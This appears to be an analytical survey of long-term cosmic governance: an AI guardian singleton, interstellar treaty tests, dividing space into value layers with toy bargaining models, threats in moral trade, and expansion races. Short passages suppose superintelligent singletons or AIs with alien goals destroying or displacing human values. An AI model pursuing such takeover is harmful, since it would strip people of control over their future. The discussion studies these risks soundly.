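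An AI guardian of the commons is a single AI that oversees everyone. It would protect cultures that put no effort into defending themselves and forbid anyone from building a dangerous rival. It would also restrain groups that copy themselves without limit, for example by making a person's children or copies divide that person's share of resources. Everyone would know about other worlds and be free to move to them, and two groups could fight a war if both wanted to.

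These aims fit non-interference closely, much as UniGov's do. The guardian would still be a singleton, limited only by the values its makers gave it. Holding it to account is a separate problem. In the toy example, it corresponds to the force of 120 units with a promise of good behaviour.

Someone can support a guardian as a gamble, granting that most superintelligent singletons would destroy everything of value but thinking the alternative worse. Let *p* be the chance that a guardian turns out well, and *q* the chance that a world without one does. If the good outcomes are equally good and the bad ones equally bad, building the guardian makes sense only if *p* is greater than *q*. Someone who believes that competition always ends with whatever copies itself best taking over will set *q* at zero, and should then accept a guardian with a one in a hundred chance of turning out well.

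Assadi's paper gives reasons to set *q* higher. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example, since early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers but could support larger populations and take the hunter-gatherers' land. A world government could prevent such a future, but so could strong coordination among many powers, or technology that favours defence so heavily that communities can ignore their competitors.

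If only a world government, strong coordination or a large defensive advantage can prevent an evolutionary future, the chance of that future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is no world government, and somebody gives a 60% chance that strong coordination also fails and, if it does, a 70% chance that defence has no great advantage. The probability that competition shapes the future is then at least 42% (0.6 × 0.7). If that outcome counts as bad, *q* can be at most 58%. The percentages are only an illustration, and Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be. But *q* is zero only for someone who is certain that both alternatives will fail, or that they would not help.

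### Haqq-Misra's test for governing between stars

In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Jacob Haqq-Misra (2023) proposes comparing models of interstellar government by three criteria. A model should be compatible with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which 115 states have joined. It should also fit historical precedent, which leads him to expect that major spacefaring states will resist new organisations with authority over them, that some will refuse compulsory sharing of resources, and that too few will join new space treaties for those treaties to matter. Finally, it must meet hard constraints: the technology must work, a plausible path must lead there from the present, and people must be able to live within their resources for generations.

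The table applies the test to an interstellar federation and to mutual monitoring among independent powers.

| Part of the test | Federation | Mutual monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | States may not claim territory in space, so member worlds would have an uncertain legal basis. Each state keeps jurisdiction over the craft and crew it launches, and would have to give this up | States may already visit one another's stations on other worlds, with notice and on a reciprocal basis. A ban on military bases there would restrict the machines that respond to attacks |
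| Precedent | Poor fit. The United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it set up an authority over the seabed | Better fit. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty run it themselves, without a higher authority |
| Technology | Laws and appeals take years to cross between stars | Inspectors cannot readily visit, and remote data arrive years late |
| Path from the present | States would have to surrender sovereignty | Rivals would have to install the system together |
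| Living within resources | Could set common limits, if distant worlds obeyed | Could detect a breach, but the powers would have to agree on limits first |

Mutual monitoring does better on law and precedent, mainly because it creates no superior authority. Neither design does well on technology once members live around different stars. Under either, each star system would need local institutions that could act without waiting for the others.

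Haqq-Misra intends the test for comparing models, not for passing or failing them, and some parts of it are weaker than others. States can leave or ignore a treaty. The precedents come from a few twentieth-century agreements among human governments, and he calls them a working hypothesis that could be wrong. A civilisation that had lived around another star for a thousand years would have little reason to feel bound by any of these agreements, so the first two parts of the test are more useful for judging how an order might start than whether it would last. The hard constraints would still apply later, although new technology could relax some of them.

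### How such an order could begin

Assadi thinks a world government is more likely to arise through a mixture of voluntary agreement and conquest than through either alone. Existing international bodies mostly lack the power to force countries to comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it believes is building weapons, but cannot send troops to stop it. If such bodies could directly enforce their decisions, they would have become a world government. The push for a world government might also come from a movement that nobody foresees. In the year 600, someone asking which state might come to rule both the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium, and missed the rise of Islam.

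Crawford proposes a gradual version of the voluntary route. The UN could give oversight of space to its Trusteeship Council, which no longer has any territories to supervise, and set up a world space agency. As these bodies gained authority, the UN might develop into a federal government, or another body might replace it. An old objection from the political scientist Hans Morgenthau is that the Americans were a community before they had a common state, while humanity is not. Crawford hopes that seeing Earth from space will help create a shared identity. Astronauts report such a feeling, but this is weak evidence about the billions of people who stay on Earth. Loyalty to Earth might also mean little to people born on Mars, or to AIs designed by a rival civilisation.

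Conquest becomes easier if growth speeds up in one place. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But that would require the country's economy to grow more than 100-fold relative to the rest of the world's, while Britain's grew about 17-fold. Relative growth of 17-fold would take a country from 15% to about 75%. That would still be an enormous lead, but wealth alone may not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would.

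Nuclear weapons also make the attempt dangerous for everybody. A power has a reason to strike first if it expects a rival to take over the world soon. Foresight Institute argues that this holds even if the rival's superintelligence is impossible, as long as people believe in it. An active shield would raise the same fear, because a country able to install one with safeguards could also install one without them. All sides would benefit from installing it together, but each would worry that another was about to install one first. Foresight Institute admits that it has no simple answer, and that the shield might itself be a permanent military takeover.

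Rivals have the most reason to accept common limits while none of them knows who will come out ahead. Crawford expects governments for Earth and for space to develop together over roughly the next century. If AI gives one country or company a decisive lead well before then, a federation or a monitoring pact will need that leader's consent, and the leader will have the least to gain from either.

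## Dividing space into layers for different values

Layered division allocates regions of space to different values, so that nobody has to settle which values are right. A power with a decisive lead would give up a great deal by joining a federation. It would give up much less by leaving other people the places they care about most, if it had little use for those places itself, and layered division relies on this possibility. *Stratified Utopia*, an exploratory 2025 essay by Nardo, gives the most detailed version and also proposes firewalls around the inner layers.

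### Mundane and exotic values

Nardo begins with two kinds of values that one person can hold at once. Mundane values include going to parties at the weekend, winning the respect of friends and raising children. Exotic values include maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. The two conflict if both apply everywhere, because a universe rebuilt to hold as much wellbeing as possible would leave no room for ordinary life. But satisfying them mostly takes different resources, so Nardo thinks both could be 99% satisfied.

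| | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| How much they want | Enough for life on a human scale, after which more adds nothing | As much as possible, with twice the resources counting as twice as good |
| When they want it | In the near future | At any time, with all times counting equally |
| What it is made of | Physical things and living bodies | Anything that carries out the right computation, including simulated worlds |
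| Whom they deal with | Those they can affect in the ordinary way | Also civilisations too distant ever to meet, in the hope that similar minds will choose to cooperate |
| Resources that suit them | The solar system, perhaps the nearby galaxies, over the next million years | Galaxies billions of light-years away, and the ages after the last stars burn out |

The design works only to the extent that people who want distance from Earth also want distance from familiar human life, and vice versa. These preferences often go together, but not always. Someone might want a mechanical body and also want to live in the real Paris. Someone else might have ordinary tastes and want trillions of happy, recognisable people in distant galaxies.

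In the essay, Nardo divides space into shells around Earth, each suited to more exotic values than the one inside it. Nardo describes ten levels and warns readers not to take the details too seriously.

| Level | Name | Life there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humane world | People drive to school, do ordinary jobs and go to parties, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming |
| 1 | Better governance | People reason better, alone and together, and institutions no longer fail to coordinate |
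| 2 | Longevity | People live for centuries |
| 3 | Post-scarcity | Material goods are abundant |
| 4 | Biological transhumanism | People redesign their living bodies as they like |
| 5 | Mechanical transhumanism | Some bodies are machines |
| 6 | Virtual worlds | Minds with human psychology live in simulations, under whatever physics suits them |
| 7 | Non-human minds | Agents pursue things that humans value, such as discovery or freedom, but are not human in any meaningful sense |
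| 8 | Optimised welfare | Beings feel as good as possible, perhaps as vast numbers of tiny blissful minds or as one enormous mind |
| 9 | Sludge | Matter takes whatever form best satisfies fully idealised values, possibly with nobody there to experience it |

For level 9, Nardo borrows a thought experiment from Joe Carlsmith. In it, a vastly enhanced version of Carlsmith shows him its ideal world, where light bounces in complex patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. It cannot explain the appeal to him, and when he asks whether the arrangement is conscious, it replies that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith himself is more attracted to a field of happy puppies. In a layered universe, he could have the puppies near Earth while his enhanced self built its machines in another galaxy.

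### Four premises and their probabilities

Nardo puts the chance of something like this at about 5%, based on four premises:

1. Efficient allocation (75%): each resource goes to the values that care about it most.
2. Value composition (50%): when the division takes place, mundane and exotic values have comparable influence and nothing else dominates.
3. Resource compatibility (45%): they still want different resources at that point.
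4. Persistence (30%): the division lasts.

Nardo expects very different processes to lead to efficient allocation. In a market, people with mundane values would sell their claims to distant galaxies in return for guarantees about Earth. An autocrat who held both kinds of value would use each resource for the value it served best, and so would a singleton that acted on what humanity would want after long reflection. Even in a war, Nardo argues, each side would spend its forces on the territory it cared about most. The argument about war is weak. One commenter on the essay expected the winner to take everything, which seems more likely whenever one side is much stronger, since a side with exotic values would have some use for Earth's matter too.

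Nardo thinks that most people hold both mundane and exotic values, and that people with exotic values have disproportionate wealth and influence over AI. An AI with alien goals could still displace both kinds of value, as could what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that value only growth. Expanding alien civilisations might also leave less space to divide. Nardo cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets them after 200 million to 2 billion years, when it holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Nardo worries that this could be too little even for mundane values, but those need only a small part of one galaxy, so nearly all of the loss would fall on exotic values.

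To test whether mundane values depend on the stars, Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than expected, and finds that this makes no difference to the part of the mind that enjoys parties. Nardo admits that such introspection is unreliable, because people think about the universe abstractly and about parties concretely. Ordinary wishes can also create demand for galaxies indirectly. If someone tells an AI to make as much money as possible, there is no upper limit on what it will try to acquire. People who compete for status might also grab stars to outrank one another, although Nardo expects them to prefer scarce land near Earth, much as people now show off wealth with expensive possessions rather than heavy ones.

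The lowest figure is for whether the layers would last. Binding agreements or a large advantage for defenders could hold them in place. But the descendants of people who sold the stars may come to want them, and would then have a reason to take them back.

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.3, or about 5%. This is valid if the premises are independent, or if each figure already assumes that the earlier premises hold. The persistence figure seems to assume this, since its premise concerns a division that already exists, but the essay does not say whether the others do. If neither condition holds, the total could be anywhere from zero to 30%, the lowest of the four figures. The premises are probably connected. For example, an AI able to make unbreakable promises would make both the trade and its survival more likely. If persistence had a 60% chance when the other three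 premises were true, the total would be about 10%. An early division has mixed effects, because mundane values will have changed little by then but will have more time to change afterwards.

Nardo calls the multiplication naive, and later gave a range of 5% to 10% in reply to a critic who had complained that the essay started from an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it. Nardo agreed and said it would have been sounder to start with the most likely future and then ask how desirable it was.

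### The bargain in numbers

A small model supports the claim that both sides can gain. Let *x* and *y* be the shares of near and distant resources, respectively, that go to exotic values. Utility measures how well a side does by its own standards. Mundane utility is 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*), so all the near resources are worth 100 to the mundane side and all the distant ones only 1. The exotic side has the opposite priorities, and its utility is *x* + 100*y*.

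If the two sides split everything equally, *x* and *y* are both 0.5, and each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything distant, *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, and each side gets 100 out of a possible 101. Compared with the equal split, each side gives up something worth 0.5 to it and gains something worth 50.

Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this outcome if failed talks result in the equal split. John Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Each side gains 49.5 under both.

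Now suppose the mundane side comes to value distant resources as much as near ones, so that its utility is 100(1 − *x*) + 100(1 − *y*). The exotic side's utility stays the same.

| Division | *x* | *y* | Exotic utility | Mundane utility, original | Mundane utility, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Layered | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
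| Best bargain with the changed values | 0 | 0.7525 | 75.25 | 100.25 | 124.75 |

The layered division now gives the mundane side no more than an equal split would, so that side has no reason to agree to it. Under both theories, the mundane side instead gets all of the near resources and about a quarter of the distant ones. Each side still gains, but only 24.75, half as much as before, and neither gets close to 99% of what it wants.

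A much smaller change would upset the clean division. Under Nash's theory, the division survives until the mundane side values all distant resources together at about 50, half as much as the near ones. Suppose the near region is the Milky Way, there are 10 billion other reachable galaxies, and the value the mundane side places on them adds up across galaxies. It would then pass the threshold once it valued the average distant galaxy at more than one twenty-billionth of the Milky Way. *If the stars were given out today* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 20 billion galaxies, which would halve the threshold to one forty-billionth. Mundane values therefore have to be almost completely indifferent to distant galaxies for the clean division to survive.

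### Whether the division is desirable

Nardo defends the layered division with a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", under which nobody who pictures the best future should grieve for something it has lost. A universe converted entirely to blissful machinery would fail this test, because many people would mourn Earth.

The division also suits someone who is unsure which values are right. If both utilities in the original model are rescaled so that the best possible result scores 1 and the worst scores 0, the layered division scores about 0.99 on both scales, while giving everything to exotic values scores 1 on their scale and 0 on the other. Someone who maximises the expected score should therefore choose layers unless they are more than 99% sure that exotic values are correct. But someone who instead follows only the moral theory that seems most likely would give exotic values the whole universe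 even with 51% confidence in them.

Nardo argues that a deal giving one side 99% of the stars need not be greedy, because fairness depends on how much each side wants what it gets. Nardo compares measuring fairness in stars to old economic theories that measured value in gold or labour. This is a good argument if people with mundane values know what they want. But Nardo concedes that they might want distant resources after more reflection. The deal would then satisfy only their earlier preferences, and they would have given up nearly everything before they knew how much it mattered to them.

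### Division by region or by era

People could also divide time. For example, everything, including Earth, might be used for mundane values for the first million years and for exotic values after that. Nardo prefers division by region, mainly because people care about what happens to their descendants and their sacred places. Under division by era, everybody born after the deadline would lose both, and somebody would have to tell them that their time was over. Division by region also has clearer precedents.

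Borders in time have some precedents. Britain held Hong Kong's New Territories on a 99-year lease, and in 1997 it handed them to China along with the rest of the colony. But by then China was far stronger in the region, and the residents had little say. If the people living on Earth after a million years were strong enough to refuse to hand it over, they would have a strong reason to do so, because they would already have received what the agreement promised them. When space is divided by region, each side holds what it wants most from the start and has less to gain by breaking the agreement.

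The concern for descendants does not fit well with Nardo's definition of mundane values as mostly about the near future. Nardo accepts that these values are long-term in some sense, even though they do not call for more and more resources. Accepting this takes very little from the exotic side, since the mundane side would still need only a small region, even if it kept that region for ever.

Even then, leaving the inner layer alone would not be enough. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill expects Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. After that, its inhabitants would have to shade the planet, move it or leave it, and they might need energy and materials from the outer layers to do so. A treaty that promised them Earth for ever would need to promise those supplies as well.

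### The Milky Way for everything else

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a simpler version with two layers. Most people have common-sense moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group ends up with a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

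The utilitarians might reach the layered division by trade even if they started as a small minority. If they held 10% of all resources, they would begin at 10.1 in Nardo's original model and the majority would begin at 90.9, and the layered division would still raise both to 100.

Dividing space into layers is an example of moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better as they see it. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob could start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. Highly capable AI advisers would remove some reasons to trade, such as different forecasts of the future, but Forethought expects others to remain. Some groups will want a particular place, or want things sooner, and more cautious groups will prefer a nearby star to a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. AI could also make unbreakable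 contracts possible.

Trade achieves much less between groups that all want as much as possible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two groups with a galaxy each, one devoted to pleasure and the other to freedom. If they designed a society that was almost perfect by both standards, each would in effect have two galaxies instead of one, so trade can at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require one design that was nearly ideal for a hundred different groups. Similar values may even make a deal harder. Two religions that put worship above everything else but worship different gods have little to offer each other, and either might trade more easily with environmentalists.

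A layered division can therefore settle the dispute between people who want Earth and people who want galaxies, but not the disputes among those who want galaxies, who would hold nearly all the resources. One of Nardo's critics thought the layered universe would waste more than 90% of its possible value, perhaps more if much of it became level 9 matter. Someone with different exotic values would disagree, and putting both of them in the outer layers would not resolve their disagreement.

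Forethought suggests an alternative to dividing the outer galaxies by value. Suppose a million people own one galaxy each. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as some shared good, such as new flourishing civilisations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Without an agreement, they each fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain.

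But each owner would do even better by letting the others pay. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts that would solve this problem and found none that looked reliable, so for now it favours one or a few governments with the power to tax. This would reintroduce a strong central authority in the layers where distance makes one hardest to run.

### How threats can spoil the bargain

Moral trade requires people to reveal what they care about, which others can use to hurt them. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. She can commit to mistreating many animals unless he gives her resources that she will use for something he thinks worthless. Forethought points out that Bob would have preferred a world without Alice, whether or not he complies.

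The bargaining model suggests that extortion would be most effective among rivals for the same galaxies, as in the outer layers. If the exotic side threatens to wreck everything the mundane side holds should talks fail, and would lose nothing by doing so, the mundane side's fallback drops to zero. With the original numbers, both sides still get 100 under Nash's theory, because the exotic side already has nearly everything it wants. But if the mundane side also wants distant resources, it loses its quarter of them under the same threat, falling from 124.75 to 100, while the exotic side rises from 75.25 to 100.

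Some people may carry out their threats. MacAskill considers a future in which they spend 1% of all resources on making things as bad as possible for somebody. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of its maximum. If bad things count 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than nothing. People also disagree morally about how heavily to weigh suffering against happiness.

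Laws against threats are hard to write. Courts punish threats of violence, but Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money and tell her that he will be miserable without it. Someone able to create minds that suffer whenever a rival refuses to pay could exploit this gap in the law on a huge scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not examined threats closely and that little public research on them exists, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

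Shared goods do not remove the problem, because, as Forethought notes, a group able to act together for something all its members want may also be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Nardo describes an extreme case, a "stratified dystopia" with the same layers as the utopia, each as bad as possible by its own standards. Ordinary suffering continues on Earth, the middle layers contain tortured bodies and simulated hells, and the furthest galaxies hold matter designed to produce only pain.

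### Jerusalem and the rest of Earth

Layering also fails when two groups want the same place near home. Jerusalem is the usual example. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Nardo raised this case in a reply to a critic and conceded that it violates the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle.

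The essay treats holy places as evidence for the design. A believer who cares about Jerusalem or Mecca will not accept a replica, and so has no reason to compete for distant galaxies. But for the same reason, the side that loses the site may not accept any number of galaxies as compensation.

Rival groups can sometimes share a site. In Jerusalem, six Christian denominations use the Church of the Holy Sepulchre under Ottoman-era rules that fix who may use which part and when. This works because each can worship while the others' altars stand. Sharing does not help if one group's hopes require another's building to be removed. The groups could draw lots, which gives each an equal chance but leaves one with a permanent loss. They could also keep things as they are, which favours whoever holds the site now. All these solutions need an authority that both sides obey, so the inner layer would still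 need ordinary politics.

Earth as a whole poses a similar problem. A reader asked whether people who wanted to live for ever, or to have a mechanical body, would have to leave Earth. Nardo answered that this seemed a plausible bargain, but that they could stay if people with mundane values turned out not to mind having them as neighbours.

Leaving might suit someone who cares more about the new life than the old place, but it would be much harder for a woman who wants to live for 500 years in the village where her parents are buried. Offers of equally good land elsewhere also have a bad history. Under the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the US government offered Native American nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own, and thousands of people died when it forced them to move.

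A market in places could sort people by how attached they are to Earth. Those who would rather have a galaxy would leave, and those who would give one up for a lifetime on Earth would stay. But too many people might want to stay, and the market would not determine what rules those who stayed should live under.

In another reply, Nardo imagined everyone staying on Earth while also having millions of copies in space. People might then agree that the Earth copies should remain traditional humans, since this would restrict only a tiny fraction of each person's copies. Like uplift by copying, this arrangement helps only people who regard their copies as themselves.

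### Values that object to what happens anywhere

Moral values often extend to what other people do, whereas in ordinary trade a baker does not usually care who eats the bread. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong will think it wrong in every galaxy, and will not be content with a region where it is banned. A critic of *Stratified Utopia* described two people who could never compromise, because each would consider the other's utopia worse than empty space. One sees the natural world as full of suffering, and the other thinks life in surroundings managed entirely by AI is torture for everyone involved.

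Nardo replied that the essay is about the values people actually hold, not every value somebody could invent. People who want to end suffering in nature, such as the writer Brian Tomasik, usually care about the amount of suffering and about the distant future, so they should care far more about other galaxies than about wildlife on Earth. Nardo had no good answer for a value that is satisfied only if there is no suffering on Earth, but thought such a value was rare. The critic agreed that the question was empirical, but pointed out that someone will lose in any future because both Tomasik and people who value nature for its own sake exist.

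The reply deals with the conflict on Earth but moves it to the outer layers. Those who care most about suffering in distant galaxies have the most reason to object to what those with other exotic values do there.

The original bargaining model can include the mundane side's objection to exotic uses of distant space by subtracting *cy* from mundane utility, where *c* is how bad the mundane side would find it if exotic values used all of that space. If *c* is 40, the mundane side gets 30.5 from an equal split and 60 from the layered division, so it still agrees to the layered division. If *c* is 150, it gets −24.5 from an equal split and −50 from the layered division. The mundane side would refuse the layered division once *c* is above 99, because an equal split would then be better for it.

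The parties could try to make *c* smaller. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything, and gives toy examples in which people who want to reduce suffering gain from trade. An exotic society might use 1% of its resources to ensure that none of its minds suffers, which could satisfy most people who object to it because of suffering. This measure would not satisfy someone who finds a galaxy full of blissful machines repellent in itself.

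If every such objection counted, anyone could veto anyone else's utopia. Bader's defence of Nozick avoids this by counting only people's preferences about their own community, which means that an opponent of slavery's objection to slavery elsewhere doesn't count. Majority rule carries the opposite risk of banning too much. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that majorities might ban the best things in the universe, and compares this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs.

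One compromise would be to ban a short list of acts in every layer, most obviously causing severe suffering. Someone would then have to inspect the outer layers, where the largest populations might live, even though the furthest are billions of light-years away.

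## Expansion races and competitors that want only growth

A treaty that reserves distant galaxies for particular values, or bans cruelty in them, will fail if the fastest settlers take those galaxies first. Competition for space could go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. One is a wasteful race, in which every party uses up resources to arrive early, though all of them would gain if they all slowed down. The other is a contest with what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that value only growing and burning resources as fast as possible and so have no wish to slow down.

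A toy example shows how the two differ. Suppose two civilisations compete for 1,000 stars. Settling at an economical speed uses up 10% of each star's resources, and racing uses up 40%. The civilisations get 500 stars each if they travel at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets 900. The table gives the racer's score, in stars' worth of resources, for two kinds of values.

| What the civilisation values | Neither races | It races alone | Both race |
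|---|---|---|---|
| Resources left to live on | 450 | 540 | 300 |
| Resources burned on the way | 50 | 360 | 200 |

A civilisation that wants resources to live on is tempted to race because it would score 540 if it alone raced and 450 if neither did. It also fears being the only one not to race, which would leave it with a score of 90. If both expect to race, both would gain from an enforceable treaty that raised their scores from 300 to 450. A locust would lose by signing, since the treaty would cut its score from 200 to 50.

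### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models the race mathematically, partly to explain why astronomers see no aliens. It treats stars as oases and probes as seeds. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and sends out more seeds. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so the first to arrive keeps them. Colonists vary in what they want, and each colony acts on its own wishes.

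Suppose one colony grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds towards stars 20 light-years away. The flight takes 200 years and one seed in 100 survives, so the colony founds ten more. A rival colony launches 100 seeds after only 60 years and founds just one. After 3,900 years, the rival's descendants are 300 light-years out and the first colony's are only 260. A colony that expects more than one seed to survive can always spread faster by launching fewer seeds sooner. Hanson concludes that this surplus disappears at the very front, where on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found a new one.

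In Hanson's model, colonists at the leading edge come to value mainly what keeps them there, whatever the first settlers wanted. Those who fall behind but keep the same values hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the model, a race would therefore use up only the resources that support fast growth. Slower settlers with other values might make good use of the rest, though Hanson says he hardly considered this possibility.

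The assumption about property matters most. Hanson thinks it would be hard to enforce claims against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, but he leaves property rights and other coordination among colonies to later research. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In the earlier model, even ruthless racers might leave time for an agreement. In the two cases Hanson could prove, colonists who want their descendants to stay at the front should wait to launch until growth at home has slowed.

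Selection of this kind needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's seeds make short hops, whereas probes that fly directly to distant galaxies would pass through few generations and so have less opportunity to evolve. *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, draws on an earlier calculation that one solar system could supply enough probes to settle a sizeable part of the visible universe. If so, the parties could race without using up much of the commons.

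### What early use costs

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy if it waited to use it. They call this waiting aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot seasons.

The estimate relies on a physical law that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Even the best computers must erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). As the universe expands, this radiation will cool to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years, reducing the minimum energy for each erasure by a factor of 10³⁰. The energy in the Earth's mass would then power more computing than the energy in the whole observable universe could today.

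The practical gain from waiting would be smaller, because quantum effects rather than heat set the error rate below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin. The cosmic background radiation will cool to that temperature in some 270 billion years. A civilisation that started computing then could do roughly 300 million times as much computation per unit of energy as it could now.

Waiting that long requires tight control. The paper assumes a civilisation that has solved its coordination problems, much like Bostrom's singleton, and leaves machines on guard while it sleeps. The guards stop its own members from starting early. They also restrict younger civilisations that could reduce the value of its territory, for example by banning self-copying probes, even if those civilisations have attacked nobody.

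Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the argument that a civilisation can compute more by waiting for the universe to cool. The argument assumes that the disorder computing produces can go only into the background radiation. But the present universe is full of matter at different temperatures. A civilisation can let heat flow from a hot body to a cold one, use the flow to erase errors, and leave the disorder in the cold body. The amount it can erase depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, not on how cold the sky is, so it loses nothing by computing now.

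A civilisation gains from waiting only after it controls all the matter within reach and has brought it to a single temperature. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to *r* − 1 − ln *r*, where *r* is the matter's temperature divided by the sky's. If the two start equal and the sky cools to a tenth of its original temperature, a civilisation that waits until the end gets 10 − 1 − ln 10, or about 6.7 units. If it also uses the temperature difference once partway through, when *r* is about 3.2, it gets about 1 unit each time. If it uses every tiny difference as it appears, it gets almost nothing.

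The rebuttal removes a reason for patience. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, because even cold, inert matter is useful. A civilisation could build containers from it, trap some of today's radiation inside and use the temperature difference once the sky has cooled. A race would still be wasteful, since fuel burned for speed sends heat into space that nobody can recover. The case for restraint should rest on that waste, not on the figure of 10³⁰.

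### When rivals have an advantage nobody can copy

The main reason to hope that decent values can survive competition is that their supporters may be able to copy whatever works for others. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) names this idea after an argument from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

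Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with similar resources and equally capable AI can turn an AI's plan for gaining long-run influence into a plan of their own. A group that starts with 99% of the world's resources should then keep about 99% of the influence. In his 2025 keynote, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian competing against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The utilitarian can do everything the machine does until the last step, then make happy minds instead of paperclips.

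AIs could do the work while people's values direct it, just as parents' values direct the work of a guard they hire for their children. Carlsmith is confident that biological humans cannot compete as workers in the long run, but he treats whether their values can compete as a separate question.

Locusts violate the assumption because they would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A civilisation that wants to live in galaxies cannot do the same without destroying them. Carlsmith lists several other ways that good values might be a handicap. The last column of the table shows whether rivals would also gain from restraint, which is the test from the toy example.

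| Handicap | Example | Could an agreement help? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral limits on methods | A civilisation refuses to lie or steal | Yes, if its rivals lie and steal only because it works |
| Harm caused by the best methods | The most efficient workers are minds that suffer | Yes, if everyone gives up such workers together |
| Something fragile to protect | Its biological humans are easy to threaten | Partly: sparing them is cheap, but threatening them is useful |
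| Concern that its values last | It keeps checking whether new AIs share its aims | Only if rivals that don't care about this accept the same delay |
| Less persuasive ideals | Its neighbours' beliefs spread more easily | Partly, through limits on persuasion |
| Caution | It stops to reflect while others launch probes | Yes, if the others also expect to learn something |

Most of these are therefore easier to deal with than locusts, because the rivals do not value the harmful behaviour for its own sake. Even a locust might accept a bargain if it cares about how much it consumes in total as well as how fast. Its neighbours could offer it more stars than it would win by racing, but it would use those stars to grow stronger, and they would need a way to enforce the deal.

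The lead that locusts (competitors that want only growth) could gain depends on how much faster they can travel. Instructions to build a good society on arrival weigh almost nothing compared with a probe's engines and shielding. If the instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after travelling 10 billion light-years, and chance collisions with dust could easily matter more.

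Near the speed of light, extra fuel adds less and less speed. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of that speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and gets it there about 90 million years sooner over a distance of 10 billion light years. That is a long lead, but matching it would take little energy by a civilisation's standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the minimum for sending small probes to every reachable galaxy at less than a minute of the Sun's output, which would rise to less than four minutes at the higher speed. Their figure leaves out the energy needed to slow down on arrival, and competitors that want only growth might find other ways to use matter to go faster. Still, a civilisation with better aims could probably keep up for most of the race and stop once few galaxies were left to claim, though it would need great patience and reliable copies of its original instructions.

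### Would advanced societies expand at all?

Both threats assume that somebody wants to expand. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced societies are more likely to resemble city-states than empires. An "empire-state" spreads across the stars to use ever more resources, while a "city-state" stays around its home star, and perhaps a few others nearby, and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently. One reason to stay compact is that messages take a long time to cross a large territory.

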